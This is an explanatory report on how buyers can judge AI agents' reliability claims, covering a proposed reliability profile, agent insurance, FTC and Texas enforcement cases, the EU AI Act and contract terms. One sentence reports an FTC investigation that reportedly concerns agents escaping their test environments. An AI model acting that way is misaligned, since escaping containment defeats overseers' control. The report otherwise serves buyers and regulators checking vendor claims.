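Hsu and colleagues propose an Agent Reliability Profile, a document that would cover one deployment at a bank or other financial firm. It would state the agent's operating boundary, the evidence, the minimum results and the conditions under which the reliability claim lapses. Their September 2026 paper is a working draft circulated for comment, so a vendor can't yet point to an established certificate of this kind.

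A profile would have one of three levels, depending on who tested the deployment.

| Level | What happens | What the firm may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The firm compiles its documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent | This is what we believe we have deployed |
| 2, validated | The firm tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions we tested |
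| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests | The same, tested by someone else |

Even an asserted profile (level 1) can expose a problem, because it records conflicts such as a policy that gives an agent read-only access when its login allows changes. Validating the profile then involves testing what the agent can actually do. Each of the four parts of the operating boundary gets its own level, and the profile's overall level is the lowest of these. If an assessor verified the permitted actions but the firm only asserted that staff approve them, the whole profile would be at level 1.

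The firm must set its floors, or minimum results, before testing begins, and failing a safety floor blocks the profile. Unlike AIUC-1, the method calls for repeated runs, with success, consistency and rule-following reported separately. However, Hsu and colleagues don't specify the number of runs or the floors. One bank could verify an agent against a floor of 90% accuracy while another validates its own agent against 99%, so a higher level doesn't mean a better agent.

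In a separate benchmark, an assessor would run agents in a shared environment on hidden, changing scenarios. This would make their results comparable, but the shared environment would differ from the one where each agent works.

Each profile would have an expiry date. Events that would ordinarily void it sooner include:

- use in a new domain
- a new type of action with more serious consequences
- the removal of a critical control
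- a new way for agents to delegate work to each other
- a change to the model or scaffold that could alter the behaviour tested

The last rule deals with the gap between AIUC-1's quarterly tests, but it could be expensive for a firm whose supplier updates its model every month. Hsu and colleagues allow partial retesting after some changes. The firm would still have to work out which tests to repeat, which is hard when the supplier doesn't explain what changed.

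The draft also handles platforms like ElevenLabs's sensibly. A platform would get its own profile, covering only what agents built on it can't do, such as reach another customer's data. Each agent would need a separate profile for its own work. If the platform failed even once to prevent something its profile ruled out, every profile that relied on it would be void.

Three of the paper's six authors work for MLCommons, the nonprofit sponsoring the profile, and another works for Zendesk, which sells customer-service agents. Hsu and colleagues say MLCommons's nonprofit status reduces commercial conflicts. That seems reasonable, but a bank would still need to know who pays the assessor at level 3.

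### What agent insurance covers

Vendors sometimes present insurance as proof that someone with money at stake trusts the agent. How much it proves depends on which losses the policy covers.

Ordinary business policies may not cover an agent's mistakes. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. Specialist policies fill some of that gap. ElevenLabs has one, and gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something incorrect. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* describes the policy as covering the actions of agents that ElevenLabs's customers deploy. Those agents don't automatically share the platform's certificate, so a customer should ask whether the policy covers an uncertified agent. Neither ElevenLabs nor Coverager gives the policy's payment limit,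 deductible, exclusions or premium.

Armilla, another specialist, designed both a product warranty and liability insurance. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, says in its profile *Armilla AI* that the company specialises in algorithmic errors, hallucinations and model drift (a decline in performance over time). The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Armilla's liability policies would pay only if the AI performed worse than expected, and gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy would not cover losses from the 5% of answers that were wrong from the start.

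This design requires someone to measure the starting accuracy. A buyer should ask for that measurement and the method behind it, which are better evidence of reliability than the existence of a policy.

### What a premium can reveal

An insurer's price reflects the claims it expects to pay, plus its costs, commission, profit and a margin for uncertainty. Suppose a seller pays $50,000 a year for up to $1 million of cover, and the insurer expects to spend 60% of the premium on claims. That $30,000 a year could mean a 3% chance of a $1 million claim or a 30% chance of a $100,000 one, and the buyer couldn't work out from either how many of the agent's answers are wrong.

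Many errors never become insurance claims. If an agent misinforms 50,000 customers and each loses $20, the total loss is $1 million. But if the policy has a $10,000 deductible per claim and each customer claims separately, the insurer would pay nothing. It could therefore profitably charge this agent's seller the same premium it charges the seller of a nearly perfect agent.

A low premium may also reflect tight limits on the agent rather than good performance. In its filing, AIUC suggests measuring exposure by the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, the records it can reach and the time needed to reverse its mistakes. An agent that can refund at most $50 should be cheaper to insure than one that can pay a $50,000 invoice, even if both run on the same model and make mistakes equally often.

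Insurers also have very little claims history to price from. By the rule of three, an insurer would need 300 policy-years without a claim to show that an agent produces less than one claim per 100 years of cover. AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone* dates the first AIUC-1-backed policy to February 2026. Even if 360 companies had bought one that month, they would not have reached 300 policy-years until around December. Those years wouldn't be fully independent, because one bad update to a widely used model could cause claims against many sellers at once.

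Without a claims history, insurers rely heavily on tests. ElevenLabs says that the certification tests produce the risk profiles insurers need. If the insurer priced the policy mainly from those tests, a seller that cites both its certificate and its insurance is using the same evidence twice. The policy provides more additional evidence if the insurer did its own testing or has since adjusted the price based on actual claims.

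The conditions of a policy are often more informative than its price. If an insurer will cover refunds only up to $500, or only when a person approves them, the buyer learns which actions the insurer considers too risky to leave to the agent.

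## What regulators and contracts can enforce

A regulator can stop a seller from advertising a false reliability figure for an AI agent, and a customer whose contract includes the figure may be able to recover money. An insurer can't stop the advertising, but it can refuse to cover an agent it distrusts.

### Evidence before advertising

US law requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim, known as substantiation, before it makes the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A seller that advertises 99% accuracy in January but first measures it in March has broken the rule, even if the result is 99%.

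The rule makes the FTC's job easier because the agency doesn't have to test the product to prove that "99% accurate" is false. It can instead ask for the seller's evidence and show that it was inadequate to substantiate the claim.

The evidence a seller needs depends partly on how it words its claim. Under an FTC policy from 1984, an advertiser that mentions a particular kind of proof, such as "tests show", must have at least that proof. For other claims, the FTC considers the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. An agent that summarises patients' records therefore needs stronger evidence than one that recommends shoes. The policy doesn't specify a number of trials. The standard for AI is still developing, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to require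 information about how the company trained and tested its model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

The evidence also has to support the claim as a reasonable customer would understand it. Suppose a support agent answers 99% of its maker's 500 test questions correctly. The maker could advertise that as a test score, but it would need evidence from customers' conversations to advertise that the agent handles customers' problems with 99% accuracy.

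### Workado's 98%

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. But the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, and Workado's customers were submitting marketing text. In tests, the detector correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

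A test with only 20 AI-written marketing texts would have revealed the problem. A detector that recognises 53% of such texts will get 16 or fewer right more than 99% of the time, while one that recognises 98% will score that low less than once in 1,000 tests.

The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC press release gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, while the analysis gives it as the accuracy on AI-generated text alone. Both contradict the 98% claim, but the coin-toss comparison may be unfair if the analysis is right. A detector that caught 53% of AI-generated text and rarely flagged human writing would be much better than a coin, which would flag half of each.

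Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that the order became final on 28 August 2025. Workado paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. It may not make claims about how well its detection products work without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. It also had to email its customers a letter that, according to CyberScoop, includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

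Under one provision, when Workado makes a claim about a detection product, it must describe the supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day. The same kind of description would help buyers of any AI product, and a buyer can ask an agent's seller for it before signing.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. In September 2024 it settled with Texas's attorney general, who had called the figures "likely inaccurate".

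By the rule of three, checkers would have to review about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to show that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000. At five minutes per output, that would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. If the checkers miss a fifth of severe errors, they would need to review 375,000 outputs. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of those summaries would contain a severe hallucination.

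The number of checks also depends on what the company counts. If each summary contains 20 statements, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 statements means roughly one bad summary in 5,000. About 15,000 clean summaries would then be enough, if errors in the same summary are independent.

Pieces denies wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". The attorney general's office didn't publish a measured rate, so outsiders can't tell from the settlement which side is right. The settlement is therefore weaker evidence against the advertised figure than the Workado case, where the FTC reported a test result.

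The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise to the state without an admission of fault. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces said in a press release described by Healthcare Dive that the settlement was not financial. For five years, Pieces must explain what any metric it advertises means and how the company calculated it. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) suggests that buyers ask other vendors the same questions. To explain how it calculated a metric, a vendor would have to include how many outputs it checked.

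### Air AI and claims about earnings

Air AI sold something closer to an agent, a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. In August 2025 the FTC sued the company, its owners and five related companies. Most of the complaint concerned Air AI's financial promises. The company allegedly told small businesses they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and promised refunds it rarely paid. Some customers lost as much as $250,000.

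In March 2026 Air AI agreed to a proposed court order with a judgment of $18 million, according to the FTC. The operators can't afford that, so they will pay $50,000, a fifth of what a single customer could have lost. The order bans them from selling business opportunities. The FTC's complaint also accused Air AI of misrepresenting how well its services performed, but neither announcement of the case mentions a test of how the software handled calls. The case therefore shows little about what evidence supports a claim like "our agent can replace your staff".

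Other cases follow a similar pattern, with large judgments for false promises of earnings and little or no money for false accuracy claims.

| Company | Disputed claim | Kind of claim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy | None |
| Pieces Technologies | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 | Accuracy | None |
| IntelliVision | Facial recognition free of gender or racial bias | Accuracy across groups | None |
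| Cox Media Group and two marketing firms | AI targets adverts using overheard conversations | What the product does | $930,000 |
| Air AI | Large earnings and guaranteed refunds, mostly | Earnings | $18 million judgment, $50,000 payable |
| FBA Machine | Income from online shops run with AI | Earnings | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |

Part of the difference comes from the law. If a company has violated only the FTC Act, the FTC must first win a final order telling it to stop, then sue again in federal court for money, as DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains. In the Air AI complaint, the FTC also cited its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, which let it seek money more directly. A vendor that exaggerates its agent's accuracy to a retailer will usually break neither rule, so the size of these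 judgments is a poor guide to how seriously the FTC takes accuracy claims.

A regulator's order can help customers even if it doesn't require the company to pay money. Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, settled FTC allegations that it made false claims about its product, and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

### The FTC in 2026

The FTC continues to bring deception cases over AI. DLA Piper counts 13 cases of exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the last eight involved marketing to other businesses. In the latest, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold an advertising service that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices. The FTC alleged that no such tool existed and that the firms were reselling email lists. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

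Elsewhere the agency has become more cautious. In December 2025 it set aside its earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It decided that selling the tool wasn't illegal just because customers could misuse it. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the result as a dual approach, with less enforcement over what AI products can do and continued enforcement over false statements about them. Those false statements include false accuracy figures.

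Under the FTC's July 2026 draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, hallucinations alone do not violate section 5 of the FTC Act. However, Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that misrepresenting how likely they are could count as deception. A vendor whose agent hallucinates in 3% of answers could therefore stay within the law by disclosing that rate, but would risk violating it by advertising "zero hallucinations".

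The draft otherwise helps little with accuracy claims, since it is mainly about companies that secretly steer their models' answers for ideological reasons. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) notes that a policy statement is the FTC's least binding tool and that Air AI is the only real enforcement example in the draft. It also cites reports that many staff have left the FTC's technology office, so the agency may struggle to test products itself. This would matter less in substantiation cases, where the seller has to supply the evidence.

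FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also said that companies are responsible for what their agents do. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" and concludes that companies will in effect need unalterable logs of who authorised each task and with what limits. That is sensible advice, but it goes further than what Ferguson said, and no FTC rule specifies what an agent's log must contain. Zweifel-Keegan also describes the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which reportedly concerns safety controls, customer data and agents that escaped their test environments, rather than accuracy claims.

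Buyers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can under some state laws. The Texas law used against Pieces, for example, covers businesses with assets under $25 million. Rival vendors can sue each other under the federal Lanham Act, but they generally have to prove that a claim is false, not just that it lacks evidence.

### What the EU will require

The EU AI Act requires sellers to declare accuracy, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups. The provider, usually the seller, must state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use, along with known circumstances that could make performance worse.

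The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider could declare 85% if that is appropriate for the purpose. The Act also leaves the choice of metric largely to the provider, who could declare pass@1 without saying how often the agent succeeds eight times in a row. The duty to perform consistently might cover that gap, but its wording seems to concern decline over time more than differences between identical runs.

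For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so the declared figure is another vendor-run evaluation. The provider has more at stake, though, because regulators can demand the technical documents and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A log could meet the requirement and still omit something an auditor needs, such as which version of a policy applied.

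The dates depend on the kind of system. Zhao and colleagues give 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education and decisions on individuals' credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery. The original Act set August 2026 and August 2027. If a buyer asks for an Article 15 accuracy statement in December 2026, the seller doesn't yet have to provide one.

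Most agents sold for routine office work will probably fall outside these duties. Agents that handle returns, invoices or coding are not normally high-risk, even if they can lose a lot of money, but an agent that ranks job applicants is. An Annex III system can also be exempt from the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. The provider makes that judgement itself and must document it.

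Using an agent for a new purpose can change its legal status. A retailer that uses a general support agent to screen job applications may become the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to declare the system's accuracy. Ordinary advertising law still applies to claims about agents outside the high-risk class. A 2006 EU directive lets courts and authorities require advertisers to produce evidence for factual claims, including claims made to businesses.

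### US banks

US guidance from 2011 told banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it, and to keep monitoring its results. The federal banking agencies issued new guidance, SR 26-2, in April 2026, but Hsu and colleagues report that it doesn't apply to generative AI or AI agents. A bank can therefore no longer cite federal model guidance as the reason an agent's vendor must provide validation evidence, though it still has to obey consumer protection law and manage its risks soundly.

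Hsu, who used to run one of these agencies, and colleagues warn that regulators could respond crudely to a serious incident if there is no shared way of describing agents by then. Their proposed profile would fill that gap, so they have an interest in the argument, but it's plausible. Meanwhile, banks have to get the evidence through their contracts. In 2023 the agencies advised them to write performance measures and audit rights into agreements with suppliers, which is good advice for other buyers too.

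### Putting the figure in the contract

An advertised reliability figure may not be part of the contract. Many software contracts say that the written document is the entire agreement, which can exclude claims made on the seller's website or in a sales call. The buyer should have the figure written into the contract as a warranty, a promise that the product will perform as stated.

The online retailer whose seller claimed 99% accuracy could ask for terms like these.

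| Term | What the retailer could ask for |
|---|---|
| System covered | A schedule listing the model version, scaffold, tools, permissions, hosting and the person responsible |
| Acceptance test | The retailer grades 2,000 random conversations from a trial month, and the full fee starts if there are 11 errors or fewer |
| Warranty | An error rate of at most 1%, which the seller has breached if a quarterly sample of 2,000 contains 30 errors or more |
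| Changes | 30 days' notice of any change to the schedule, and access to the new version for testing |
| Logs | Every action with its amount, recipient and the versions in force, exported daily to storage the retailer controls |
| Testing | Permission to test at any time, including attempts to talk the agent past its limits, and to share the results |
| Remedies | Part of the fee held back until each sample passes, and the right to leave after two breaches in a row |

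The threshold in the acceptance test requires the seller to show that the agent is good enough. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass about 70% of the time, and one at exactly 1% only about 2% of the time. A seller should therefore promise a higher error rate than it has measured. The threshold in the quarterly check requires the retailer to show that the agent is too error-prone. An agent at exactly 1% would fail about 2% of these checks, one at 1.5% about half, and one at 2% about 95%.

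The contract also has to specify what happens if the acceptance test is inconclusive, with 12 to 29 errors. The retailer could pay a reduced fee for another month while it grades a new sample. Without such a term, the seller and the retailer will argue over whether to treat the result as a pass or a failure.

Hsu and colleagues' definition of a deployment is a good checklist for the schedule because it includes items a buyer might forget, such as where the model runs. The schedule should also list the effort setting and the seller's instructions. Sellers depend on their own suppliers for notice of changes. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, so a seller that builds on Claude could easily promise its buyers 30 days.

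A logging term should specify what each entry contains. Zhao and colleagues found that a draft internet standard for agents requires logs to record the action requested, but not details such as the recipient. They also suggest recording the version of the model, the tool descriptions and the approval settings for each run. These records let the retailer detect a change the seller didn't announce. Daily export keeps the seller from quietly rewriting old entries, though it won't reveal an action the agent never logged.

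The retailer needs express permission to run hostile tests because software terms often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. The right to share results overrides any clause that bans publishing benchmarks.

### What standard terms say instead

Standard terms offer much less. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 provided Claude "as is", without promising that its outputs would be accurate or error-free. Customers had to decide whether an output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it. The terms generally capped liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months.

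These disclaimers are reasonable for a company that sells a general model, because it can't know whether a customer will use the model to write poems or pay invoices. They are harder to justify for a company that sells a finished support agent and advertises its accuracy at that one job. Such a company gets no accuracy warranty from the model's developer, so it bears the risk of any warranty it gives. Some will accept that risk, as Fini and Intercom do by guaranteeing resolution rates, though neither guarantee covers wrong answers.

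A disclaimer in the contract doesn't stop the FTC from acting, since fine print generally can't correct a misleading headline claim, but it can leave the buyer without compensation. If the retailer pays $120,000 a year and the agent leaks customer data at a cost of $2 million, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit recovery to 6% of the loss. The retailer could accept that cap for ordinary mistakes and negotiate a higher one for actions outside the operating boundary, which are rarer but can be far more expensive.

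A promise of compensation is also worth only as much as the seller can pay. Air AI offered refund guarantees, but its customers will share $50,000. In the table, the retailer therefore holds back part of the fee, a remedy that doesn't depend on the seller's finances or on a lawsuit.

Sellers can fairly object to accuracy warranties because many errors are the customer's fault. If the retailer's help page gives an old returns deadline, the agent will repeat it. The contract can deal with this by counting an answer as an error only if it conflicts with the documents the retailer had supplied by the day of the answer. The retailer then has to keep dated copies of those documents, in case the two sides later disagree about what the page contained.

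A small shop usually has to accept the seller's terms, but it can pay monthly instead of signing an annual contract, and grade a sample of conversations before each renewal. A sample of 200 conversations can't confirm a claim of 99% reliability, because even finding no errors only rules out error rates above about 1.5%. But eight errors would be good evidence that the claim was wrong, and the shop could cancel without proving anything to the seller.
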